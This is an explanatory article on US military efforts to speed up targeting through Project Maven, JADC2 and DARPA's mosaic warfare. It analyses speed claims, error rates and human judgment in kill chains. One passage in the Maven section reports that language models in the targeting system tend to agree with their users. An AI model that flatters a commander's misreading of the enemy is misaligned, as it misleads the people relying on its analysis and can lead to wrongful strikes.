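# Project Maven, JADC2 and mosaic warfare: how US military programs pursue faster decisions

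## Why does the US military want to decide faster than its opponents?

Since 2017 the US military has created several programs to shorten the time between detecting a target and acting on it. Three of the best known are Project Maven, JADC2 and mosaic warfare, which are different kinds of programs.

Project Maven is a program of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025). It began by applying AI to drone video and later moved into targeting. Soldiers use its software, the Maven Smart System, to find targets, choose among them and send strike requests up the chain of command. All the major US combatant commands had it by January 2026, according to Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. JADC2, short for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, is an effort to connect the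 sensors, commanders and weapons of every service and, more recently, those of allies. Mosaic warfare is a concept from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which human commanders use machine planning to quickly combine many small, simple units and recombine them as the fight changes.

### A launcher that moves in ten minutes

Suppose an enemy truck carrying a missile launcher stops in a clearing, and its crew will drive off in ten minutes. A drone films it. To hit the truck, someone has to notice it in the video, establish that it is a launcher and not a fuel tanker, fix its position, check that the strike is lawful, rank it against other targets, choose a weapon, get approval and fire. Afterwards someone checks the damage. Soldiers call this sequence a kill chain, and US doctrine divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Emelia Probasco watched an Army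 corps practice much the same sequence with the Maven software. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), she describes the process without such software as manual, inefficient and open to error.

Sensor-to-shooter time is the time between a sensor detecting a target and a weapon engaging it. The example below uses invented numbers to show how software can shorten it.

| Step | By hand | With software |
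|---|---|---|
| Notice the truck in the video | 4 min | 0.5 min |
| A person confirms that it is a launcher | 2 min | 2 min |
| A commander approves the strike | 2 min | 2 min |
| Choose a weapon and send the order | 3 min | 0.5 min |
| Missile flight | 3 min | 3 min |
| **Total** | **14 min** | **8 min** |

By hand, the process takes fourteen minutes, and the missile lands in the clearing after the target has left. With software, it takes eight minutes, and the missile arrives with two minutes to spare. Human judgment takes four minutes in both cases, so its share of the total time rises from less than a third to half.

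If the enemy learns from the loss and cuts each stop to six minutes, the American side has to save more than two further minutes. Almost all the remaining time is taken up by the missile's flight and the two human checks. The American side could move its missiles closer or buy faster ones. It could also drop the confirmation step, but then it would occasionally destroy a fuel tanker by mistake.

### Boyd's loop

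The view of combat as a race to make decisions owes much to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. Boyd said that people in conflict repeatedly observe, orient (make sense of what they see), decide and act, a cycle now known as the OODA loop. The idea grew out of the Korean War, in which F-86 fighters did consistently well against MiG-15s. According to a summary of Boyd's ideas by INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research, differences in armament, speed, maneuverability and pilot training could not explain the F-86's success. Boyd came to stress how quickly a side recognizes that conditions have changed.

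Boyd recommended speed as a means of disrupting the enemy's orientation. One of his briefing charts, reproduced in Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010), advises operating "at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" because a side that does so looks ambiguous to its opponent, whose mental picture stops matching events, and confusion and disorder follow. In *Science, Strategy and War* (2007), the standard study of Boyd, Frans Osinga set out to correct the popular reading that whoever completes the cycle fastest wins.

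Boyd was partly to blame for the misunderstanding, since he often briefed the loop as four steps in a row. According to DNI's review of *Science, Strategy and War*, he came to see that this could not work, because creatures that stop observing while they decide do not survive for long. He made orientation the most important part of the loop. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, James Johnson (2022) explains that orientation includes inherited traits, culture, past experience and the situation as it unfolds. Orientation shapes what people notice, choose and do, so a commander who misunderstands the situation can go through the loop quickly and still make bad decisions.

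A fast decision is of little use if it is wrong. An American team that destroys a plywood decoy in four minutes has acted quickly but wasted a missile. *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, published by the Marine Corps Association, stresses that John Boyd valued relative tempo. A side can therefore gain an advantage by slowing its opponent down, even if it doesn't speed up itself. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, an article from Marine Corps University, explains that doubt and uncertainty delay an opponent's orientation, which reduces both the speed and the quality of its decisions. For example, jamming a launcher crew's radio may extend a ten-minute stop to twenty minutes.

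Johnson reports that critics find Boyd's OODA loop of little use beyond tactical matters such as air-to-air combat, and complain that it is hard to test. Its defenders answer that Boyd meant it as an analogy for how commanders and organizations adapt. That defense is reasonable, but an analogy cannot establish that the faster side wins, let alone how much advantage a saved minute gives.

### Speed as an official aim

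The Pentagon calls its goal "decision advantage", which means making faster and better decisions than an opponent. Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, said when he presented the U.S. Navy's new AI strategy that it "enables faster, better decisions". The decoy shows that a decision can be faster without being better. But officials talk most readily about speed when they explain their programs, so it helps to ask what each program is supposed to make faster.

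Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with a two-page memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team's objective was to turn the department's enormous volume of data into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed". Work also wrote that the department had to "move much faster" in adopting AI itself, and told the team to add algorithms to existing programs in 90-day sprints.

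Work first gave the team a more modest job than either. It was to automate part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State, reducing the analysts' workload. An official news account from that year, still carried by the Department of War, describes a workforce increasingly overwhelmed by incoming data, including millions of hours of video. Work did cite "increasingly capable adversaries" as a reason for acting, but the analysts' immediate problem was having too much video to watch, which they would have faced even against an enemy with no AI.

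Brigadier General John Cogbill told the podcast Building the Base that commands might need different software, but that shortening kill chains was "universally good" and decision advantage was good for everybody. He was then deputy director of operations at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. By that time, militias had attacked US forces more than 160 times since the Hamas attack of October 2023, and CENTCOM had struck targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen within a day or two.

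The delays he described eliminating were largely clerical. Officers used to email large slide decks to each other before a targeting meeting, whereas now everyone looks at the same live display and can open the data behind each target. Few people would object to removing those delays, but "universally" also covers the time a person spends considering whether the truck is a fuel tanker.

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed an AI strategy for the whole Department of War (2026). He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", and he wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. He also set up a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. His list of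 possible barriers included testing and certification.

Most of this concerns how fast the department adopts AI. A military could install each new model within a month and still take an hour to approve a strike. One of the strategy's seven lead projects, Agent Network, does involve targeting. It is to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth also ordered measures of "operational cycle-time" for all seven projects. The public text contains no instruction to remove people from decisions to strike or to keep them involved. Fast adoption could still weaken human judgment. An officer who has two minutes to confirm a target depends on the software being right, and a department that treats testing as a possible barrier will know less about how often the software is right.

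### From speed to the removal of people

A number of writers have argued that this pursuit of speed ends with humans losing their place in military decisions. The loop compression argument, as this line of thought may be called, consists of four claims:

1. Militaries seek to decide faster than their opponents.
2. AI makes them faster.
3. Once one side speeds up, its rivals must match it.
4. Human deliberation is then the slowest step, and competition squeezes it out.

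The memoranda are good evidence for the first claim, at least in the American case, but no evidence for the second, which depends on measurements. The third claim requires that speed decide fights and that only speed can counter speed, and the launcher crew with its plywood decoy is a reason to doubt that. The fourth depends on which steps take the most time. If most of the time goes to missile flight or to waiting for a data link, removing the human saves little time.

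The best-known version comes from John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur. In a 2017 article, they revived an old word, "hyperwar", for conflict in which human decision making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop and responses become nearly instantaneous, according to the passage quoted in the American Security Project's *Hyperwar*. In an extract from their later writing, they describe people giving broad instructions while machines plan, execute and adapt, making thousands of decisions without further human input.

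In a 2017 interview with C4ISRNET, *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict*, Husain said that AI would shrink the decision loop "to nothingness" and that in most places there would be hardly any way to keep a human inside it. He said a side that kept too much human control would "suffer at the hands of tight enemy OODA loops". But he also warned that giving up too much human control too soon would put safety and transparency at risk. He expected people to keep choosing whether to start a war, and thought that pulling the trigger might still require a human for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict.

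The following year the two men wrote in the U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power* that the speed of hyperwar would come in almost equal parts from AI analysis of intelligence and AI support for commanders, as well as from autonomous weapons. By that account, software like Maven already contributes to hyperwar, though it fires nothing itself. Their articles are forecasts with little measurement to support them. Both men also had a stake in the subject, since Husain ran SparkCognition, a company that sold AI, and Allen sat on its board.

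In *Battlefield Singularity*, Elsa Kania (2017) surveyed Chinese-language sources and found that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) were writing in similar terms. They expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which the human mind can no longer keep up with the tempo of combat. People would then move from being "in the loop", where they take part in each decision, to being "on the loop", where they supervise and keep final authority. This is a milder outcome than hyperwar in its purest form, but perhaps not by much, because a supervisor who cannot follow events has little real authority.

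Kania described the PLA as being at an early stage of speculation and experiment, and she thought it unlikely that its officers agreed about taking humans out of the loop. The PLA's command culture could encourage or discourage automation, because leaders who distrust their subordinates might welcome machines that let them bypass those subordinates, but might also be too reluctant to delegate to let a machine decide.

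Her survey also bears on the third claim. PLA researchers had followed American plans closely and analyzed Deep Green in several articles. Deep Green was a DARPA project of the mid-2000s that was meant to predict how a battle might unfold and so keep the enemy "firmly inside our decision cycle". Rivals can evidently start to respond to each other's stated ambitions well before either has a working system, although studying a rival's plans doesn't mean having to match them.

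Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Kania's study, was still warning of a battlefield singularity in December 2025, in an interview that his think tank, CNAS, titled *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025).

Johnson sees much the same competitive pressure and accepts that militaries will embrace AI in pursuit of a first-mover advantage, but he reaches a different conclusion. He thinks war is too irregular for machines that learn from past data, and that human judgment will matter more as AI spreads because someone has to deal with the surprises and accidents that follow. If he is right about orientation, a military that removes its people will fight worse. His argument does not settle whether it would find that out before removing them.

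## How does Maven speed up targeting, and what do its figures measure?

Robert Work approved Project Maven after seeing a simple demonstration, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's history of the program. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until late 2021, had paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. By the end of 2017, Maven's algorithms were running in Somalia, where special operators found them useless and disconnected them. The operators later got some value from the algorithms, although more than half of the detections were wrong. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed.

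Google supplied some of the early algorithms. Its employees protested in 2018, and the company let its contract run out the following year. Cukor had also wanted Google to build a "Google Earth for war", a digital map on which a soldier could click a white dot and get its coordinates. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how he then called Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had helped bring to Afghanistan, and pitched the idea. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System (MSS). According to Manson in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Cukor and his backers had wanted AI for targeting from the outset, so the modest job in Work's memorandum was only a first step.

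"Maven" now means the whole program, including the computer-vision models that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) produces. The Maven Smart System (MSS) is the platform where soldiers see and use the results. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. A senior Pentagon official told a conference in September 2026 that the number had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Many users probably never choose a target, since the platform also handles tasks such as unit readiness reports and requests to share intelligence with allies.

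### The launcher on the screen

Suppose the missile launcher from the earlier example stops in its clearing while a targeting cell is watching through MSS. A targeting cell is the team that selects, checks and ranks targets and assigns them to weapons. The work divides roughly as follows.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gather data | Puts many feeds on one map | Choose which feeds to look at |
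| Detect | Draws a box around a possible launcher | Look for what it missed |
| Validate | Shows the image and related data | Confirm or reject the label, check that the target is lawful |
| Choose a weapon | Ranks nearby aircraft and launchers | Pick one |
| Approve | Carries the request up the chain of command | Approve or refuse |
| Strike | Transmits the order | Fire |
| Check damage | Shows new footage and stores the findings | Judge whether the strike worked |

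Much of the saving comes from the first row. Cukor told an interviewer in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. According to CSIS, CENTCOM's version of MSS drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, gives an example of how combining sources helps in its summary of an investigation by *The Economist*. Someone in Iran mentions on the messaging app Telegram that a missile launcher has passed their house, and a satellite picks up emissions from military radios nearby. Neither clue is much use alone, but Maven can match them and propose a target.

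In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Computer-vision models can search all of it, leaving people to look at the objects the models mark. To rank weapons, Maven's software compares how long each would take to strike, its distance from the target and its fuel. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to be spread across eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

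None of these savings requires anyone to think less carefully about whether the truck is a launcher. Validation is different because, although software can put the evidence in front of an officer sooner, the time needed after that depends on how carefully the officer examines it. In a passage from Manson's book that Kraus quotes, one officer described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid staccato of "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer may have been looking at a row of obvious tanks, but an observer would find it hard to tell whether that was the case or the officer had stopped checking.

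Large language models were added later. Manson says that they speed up the steps leading to a decision but do not find the targets in the images. Defense One (2026) similarly describes Anthropic's Claude, the first such model in MSS, as an add-on that helps synchronize other modules. Maven could already combine data and assess damage without it. Users can question a language model in ordinary English, have it work through documents, or use it to look up the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. Claude has been the subject of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon since early 2026.

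Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can play a larger role by processing thousands of detections, finding patterns over time, helping analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and developing possible courses of action (plans that set out which units do what, how and when). In Boyd's terms, this helps with orientation, and the results are harder to check than a box around a truck. Manson points out that these models tend to agree with the user, which is a problem when a commander has already misread the enemy.

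### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020. MilitarySpot's *Military and Industry Test AI for Warfighters* (2025) describes the series as still running last December. In the first exercise, soldiers used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open at the corps's base in North Carolina, and a Marine missile system then hit it. Each exercise starts with basic simulations and works up to units firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers sit beside the soldiers and revise the software in 90-day cycles.

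Probasco reports that the corps used MSS to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps's cell had about 20 staff, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell. The following May, NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that the 20 could "match and even exceed" the older cell, according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025).

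Probasco studied how the Army developed the software and deliberately left out the details of the system. She and her colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development exercise. The study does not define "performance" in the comparison, which could mean targets per day, minutes per target or something else. It also does not state who judged the two cells equal, how many trials there were, or how many mistakes each cell made.

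The 2003 cell also worked in a real war, against an enemy who hid and shot back, while the corps was shooting at practice targets on American ranges. It is unclear what all 2,000 people did, and whether people outside the 20 now do some of their work. At least 21 companies helped build the system, and several of their engineers were working alongside the troops when Probasco visited.

Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the development of MSS at the corps, has described a smaller saving. Hvylya reports that he said on a podcast that planning a campaign as large as the Iraq war took a tenth as many people with the system, whereas 20 people in place of 2,000 would be a hundredth. He may have meant a different comparison, since planning a war involves much more than running one targeting cell.

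But even if the hundredfold figure is right, it measures labor rather than speed. Twenty people who match the output of 2,000 are no faster than the 2,000 were. An army could use the saved labor to run more cells, send fewer people to a headquarters that the enemy might bomb, or give each target more scrutiny. Whether it goes faster depends on which it chooses.

### A thousand decisions an hour

Army leaders hoped to go much further and make 1,000 high-quality decisions in one hour, "choosing and dismissing targets", according to Probasco. In 2025, Whitworth still described this as something the Army was trying to achieve. Dismissals count as decisions, so a cell that looked at 1,000 trucks in an hour, dismissed 990 as civilian and struck ten would meet the goal.

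Retellings tend to omit both qualifications. Army Times kept "may" in its headline, *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. But Sandboxx News writes that the system already in service can nominate up to 1,000 targets per hour for strikes, and the Catalan newspaper Ara writes that the concept trains commanders to identify a thousand targets per hour. Readers of either article could easily take the figure to mean 1,000 actual strikes.

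The goal leaves little time for each decision. Twenty people working for an hour provide 72,000 seconds of work, or 72 seconds for each of 1,000 decisions. If four people have to handle every decision (one to check the label, one to check the law, one to choose the weapon and one to approve), each gets 18 seconds on average. A single commander who approves or rejects all 1,000 has 3.6 seconds for each.

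If the cell dismisses 900 of the 1,000 hourly cases before they reach the commander, the commander has 36 seconds for each of the remaining 100. Dismissing an obvious bus may take the cell a second or two, which leaves more time for the doubtful trucks. But the launcher in the earlier example took four minutes of human judgment. At that rate, 20 people who did nothing else could handle 300 cases an hour. To reach 1,000, the cell would need mostly easy cases, more people or less thought about the hard ones.

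In 2024 an officer gave a more modest estimate, that Maven made it possible to get through 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. *Killing More with Less Using AI*, an essay on a personal website, repeats the estimate, but it is a weak source that also presents the 1,000-an-hour goal as actual output. If one person handles the targets in turn, each takes 45 seconds instead of two minutes. A rate about 2.7 times as high is believable for software that removes clerical work. But the estimate is still one officer's impression, and without a record of the cases nobody can tell whether the 75 seconds saved on each target would have been spent copying coordinates or doubting the target.

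The largest daily figures come from an unnamed NGA official. Manson reports the official's claim that computer vision raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that language models have since raised it to 5,000. GZERO Media (2026) describes the 1,000 and 5,000 as targets the system could "process". The difference matters because hitting 5,000 targets also takes aircraft, crews and bombs, which a language model does not supply. Both versions describe capacity. There is no public test record behind the figures, and strike counts from the 2026 war with Iran cannot substitute for one because they do not separate Maven's contribution from everything else.

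Spread over 24 hours, 5,000 targets come to about 208 an hour, or one every 17 seconds. That is far below the Army's goal, though the two are not directly comparable because the goal includes dismissals. The official's figures also suggest that the delays were in the steps between a detection and a decision, which include both paperwork and judgment. If models that do not find targets raised capacity fivefold, then finding targets was no longer what limited the system.

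Actual counts are much lower. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to send the Ukrainians "points of interest", a more cautious term for possible targets. It shared 70 on some days and 267 on its record day, according to Kraus. The record averages about 11 an hour. These figures count packages that people actually sent to another army, but they don't show the most Maven can do, because the software was at an earlier stage and the corps was not trying to set records.

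### More targets or less waiting

All these figures measure throughput, the number of targets or decisions handled per hour or day. The launcher crew cares about latency, the time one target takes to pass through the whole process. CSIS describes the official's tenfold and fivefold gains as increases in "targeting speed", a term that doesn't distinguish throughput from latency.

Little's law, a basic result in the mathematics of queues, connects them. For a process that has settled into a steady rhythm, on average:

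cases in progress = throughput × latency

If a targeting cell takes 30 minutes per target and works on ten at once, it completes 20 an hour. If software then lets it work on 40 at once, with each still taking 30 minutes, it completes 80 an hour. An official could truthfully announce a fourfold gain, even though a launcher that stays in place for only ten minutes would still escape every time.

The same formula applies to the Army's goal of 1,000 cases an hour. If each of the 20 people works on one case at a time and no case ever waits, 20 cases are in progress and each takes 72 seconds from start to finish. If each case took eight minutes, as the launcher did with software, the cell would have about 133 cases in progress at any moment. Many of those could be waiting for a missile to arrive, which needs no human attention, while others would be waiting for a person.

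Throughput, the number of targets staff can prepare per day, matters most for fixed targets such as bunkers, which will still be in the same place tomorrow. According to Hvylya, CENTCOM keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, along with lists of schools, hospitals and other sites it must not strike, and its orders to aircraft typically look two days ahead. Latency matters more for a moving launcher, which may not be on any list and can be missed if the strike is delayed by minutes. A high daily total could consist almost entirely of bunkers, so it doesn't show how quickly staff can respond to moving targets.

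Public latency figures also exist, but it is often unclear which part of the kill chain they cover. Brigadier General John Cogbill said in a talk reported by Army Times that the "digital target pass" took 743 minutes in the first Scarlet Dragon and less than one minute by August 2024. The name suggests that the figure covers getting target data to the firing unit, but not the missile's flight or the damage check. The comparison is also between a first attempt and a process the corps had rehearsed at least ten times. Still, the delay itself must have shrunk, because doing more work in parallel would not cut a single transfer from twelve hours to a minute.

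Whitworth's claim covers more of the chain. He said that in a recent exercise one targeting cell cut the time "from sensing to target engagement" from hours to minutes, but he gave no exact times. A review of Manson's book in The Spectator Australia mentions a Russian launcher in Ukraine that was destroyed 18 minutes after someone spotted it. Although that time is impressive for a real war, it is eight minutes too long to hit the crew in the clearing.

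Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has said that a military that can cut its kill chain from hours to seconds makes its enemy obsolete (Al-Monitor, 2026). Software steps such as matching a target to a weapon could plausibly take seconds, but a whole kill chain that includes a three-minute missile flight could not.

### How often is the box right?

Speed figures mean little without error rates. In tests made public in 2024, about 60 percent of Maven's identifications were correct, compared with 84 percent for human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training data was weighted toward deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. Manson describes the same weakness at the start of the war in Ukraine, when the algorithms had had little exposure to snow or tanks, and the Americans gathered new satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight.

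Those percentages are out of date, and newer ones are hard to find. CSIS writes that by all accounts MSS has improved dramatically since the 2023–2024 exercises, but it gives no error rate. Al-Monitor reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war with Iran. Computer vision in general has improved a lot since 2024, so 60 percent is probably too low for today's models in good conditions, though that may not hold against smoke, camouflage or a well-made decoy.

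In a newer test of the technology, engineers adapted Maven's algorithms to run on board drones and trained them on a huge amount of imagery from the Pacific. Manson says the models could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer, but target recognition on drones has not been successful so far. She attributes much of this to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds of drone, so the drone results do not give an accuracy figure for MSS, where a person checks the label.

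The old figures can still show how much depends on that person. If 60 percent accuracy means that 400 of every 1,000 labels are wrong, and a careful checker catches 84 percent of those, 64 wrong labels get through. A checker who accepts everything lets through all 400. Later steps might catch some of these errors, but a commander with 3.6 seconds per target is unlikely to catch many.

Soldiers at Scarlet Dragon noticed when a change in the weather made an algorithm less accurate, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Probasco reports that operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. To notice such a decline, they had to compare the algorithm's boxes with what was in the pictures, which takes time.

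## Do JADC2 and mosaic warfare seek anything besides speed?

A targeting cell can only choose among the weapons on its screen. If the nearest ship able to hit a missile launcher reports its position on a Navy network that the cell's software cannot read, the cell will pick something farther away and perhaps strike too late. The Pentagon began JADC2 in 2019 to close such gaps between the services. In 2023 it extended the effort to allies and renamed it CJADC2, with the added C standing for "Combined". Officials describe it as a concept that guides many purchases, and each service contributes its own program: the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, the Army's Project Convergence and the Navy's Project Overmatch.

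The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides command into three functions: sense, make sense and act. For the launcher, sensing means collecting and sharing the drone's video, any radio emissions and any other information relevant to the truck. Making sense means working out what the truck is and what its crew will probably do next. Acting means deciding to strike and getting the order to whoever will fire. These functions resemble Boyd's loop, except that deciding is part of acting.

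Speed is plainly one aim, since the summary refers to acting "inside an adversary's decision cycle". But the summary also requires forces to keep operating with minimum guidance when an enemy has disrupted their sensors and communications. Junior officers would then act on what they know of a senior commander's intentions. A radio link that survives jamming is useful even if it is no faster than the old one.

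One proposal in the summary would directly affect human judgment. Under "pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", a commander would give permission in advance for certain actions if certain events occurred. For example, a commander could approve strikes in the morning on any launcher confirmed in a particular valley later that day. Removing the two-minute approval would shorten the eight-minute process in the earlier example to six minutes. A human would still have made the decision, but without seeing the truck or a school bus that had since parked beside it.

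### Why the systems don't connect

Much of the difficulty is mundane. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, describes "swivel chair" analysis, in which people retype data from several displays into another system. The services developed their equipment separately, to their own requirements, and contractors often kept the designs and software interfaces proprietary.

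The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026) quotes a Lockheed Martin executive as saying that most US defense systems communicate in about a dozen software languages. Translating directly between every pair of 12 languages takes 66 translators (12 × 11 ÷ 2), while translating each language into one shared standard takes only 12. This helps explain why the 2022 strategy relies so heavily on common data standards. But a standard helps only if programs adopt it, and the services tend to put their own programs ahead of joint ones.

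Better software cannot remove the other obstacles. Officials told GAO that moving data between classification levels contributed to some of the largest delays. Intelligence agencies have their own data standards and often do not share their data with the rest of the department. Even if Australia and Japan each have a data-sharing agreement with the United States, the Americans cannot put both on the same network unless the two countries also have an agreement with each other.

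The Pentagon originally promoted JADC2 as connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely see this as unrealistic and unhelpful. The joint team that coordinates CJADC2 has said in briefings that CJADC2 is not "primarily sensor-to-shooter". In October 2024 the team listed 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, most of which would help a commander even when there was no hurry. The functions include tracking targets continuously, generating and selecting courses of action, identifying where units lack people, and including allied forces in plans.

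### From a secret capability to a program of record

In February 2024, Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced that a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2, a first version good enough to use and improve, was ready. According to DefenseScoop's *What's next for the new CJADC2 minimum viable capability*, she called it "low latency and extremely reliable" but would not say where it was or what it was for. Combatant commands and the Joint Staff were using it in real operations, though a temporary federal budget kept it smaller than its developers wanted. Officials did not say what the latency was, so outsiders could not tell how much time the system saved.

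Fourteen months later, GAO found that the department still had no framework for guiding CJADC2 spending or tracking progress toward its goals. Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed. The department had requested more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 activities in fiscal 2025. The department partly accepted GAO's recommendation to create a framework, saying that its process for managing related programs together would provide the needed information once it matured.

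The auditors did find that some experiments had produced results. CENTCOM told them that data-sharing and processing tools from one series of experiments let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. The NGA official in Manson's book credits a tenfold gain to computer vision. If these are two accounts of the same improvement, it is unclear how much came from the algorithms and how much from putting the data in one place.

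GAO also reports that the targeting team of the 18th Airborne Corps, the unit that had done the most to develop MSS, processed 55 targets a day in support of a real operation. Corps officials believed that advanced AI could raise this to 5,000 in the future, but the corps had not reached that rate as of April 2025.

On 9 March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, wrote that MSS would become a program of record, meaning it would be formally approved and have a place in the Pentagon's budget. CSIS reports that he also moved oversight of MSS to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and asked for options to put it under a possible CJADC2 program office. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested a combined $2.3 billion for MSS and the Joint Fires Network, which gives commanders a shared picture of targets and helps them plan strikes across the services.

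JADC2 now has at its center a program built mainly by a single company, although its managers had defined JADC2 itself as not being a program. Officials from several organizations had already told GAO that they worried about becoming dependent on particular suppliers.

The Watch, a US military magazine, wrote in April 2026 that CJADC2 had moved from experimentation to operational development during the previous year. Its evidence is mostly exercises and company announcements, which don't supply the measures of progress that GAO found missing. More than 6,000 people from six countries took part in one of the exercises, the Army's Project Convergence Capstone 5, in March and April 2025. Brigadier General Zachary Miller said the Army was combining new technology with new ways of organizing to see whether they helped. The magazine describes who took part and what they practiced, but gives no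 sensor-to-shooter times.

### Machine plans and human plans

The Air Force has been more forthcoming with numbers. In 2025 it ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) to test software for battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to tasks. It said that planning in the first was seven times as fast with AI, with no more mistakes than people made. The next two produced these results:

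| Experiment | People | Software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 min | 10 plans in about 8 sec | Similar error rates, according to the program's director |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 min | Under 1 min | 48% of human plans workable, 97% for the best tool |

In DASH 2, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers had two weeks to write software that chose the best available weapon for a target. The times in the table come from Major General Robert Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) divided one rate by the other and found a 400-fold gain in throughput, but the wait for a set of plans fell by a factor of 120, from 960 seconds to eight. Colonel John Ohlund, the program's director, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*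 that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster.

Claude said that some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Ohlund said that the software made errors about as often as people did. Both statements can be true if the human plans were also faulty. Ohlund added that one company could have raised its share of sound recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent by fixing one algorithm.

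In an hour, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, an officer would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to one problem. The software therefore ranked them, and an officer who reads only the top three depends on the ranking.

In DASH 3, American, Canadian and British operators used tools from seven teams to work on harder problems that involved several services. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, reports the results. Taken at face value, they mean that an officer in that experiment would have done better to accept the best tool's plan without reading it than to write one. This is good evidence that software can improve both speed and quality, at least under the test conditions.

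Those conditions favored the software, Ohlund told Breaking Defense in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel, and put the operators under time pressure. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing material, much of which the people forgot. The company with the best tool had reworked all the data beforehand so that its software could use it. In a war, that preparation would add to the time needed to reach a decision.

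The Air Force did not publish comparable scores for the other tools. Its simulation also left out most weather. Staff added weather by hand as airfield closures and delays, so DASH 3 was a poor test of the kind of mistake Claude had described. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. If the other 12 took an hour, cutting this step from 19 minutes to 1 would shorten the process from 79 minutes to 61. The experiments continued in 2026. Henley (2026) describes a crew led by a Space Force member, working with Air Force battle managers and software developers.

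### A market for tasks

JADC2 tries to connect the forces the United States already has, while mosaic warfare would also change the forces themselves. A destroyer carries its own radar, commanders and missiles, so losing it means losing all three. DARPA proposes replacing some such units with many smaller, cheaper ones that each do one or two things.

Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020), in *Mosaic Warfare*, worked out how people might command such a force. They wrote the study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank. DARPA paid for it, and Patt had previously been deputy director of the DARPA office behind the concept. Their process has five steps:

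1. A commander enters the tasks, with their priority, timing, location and acceptable risk, and an estimate of the enemy's strength.
2. Software finds the units it can communicate with, and the commander decides which of them to make available.
3. The units "bid" for tasks by sending data on their position, abilities and condition.
4. Software combines suitable units into one or more courses of action.
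5. The commander picks a course of action, or changes the tasks and runs the software again.

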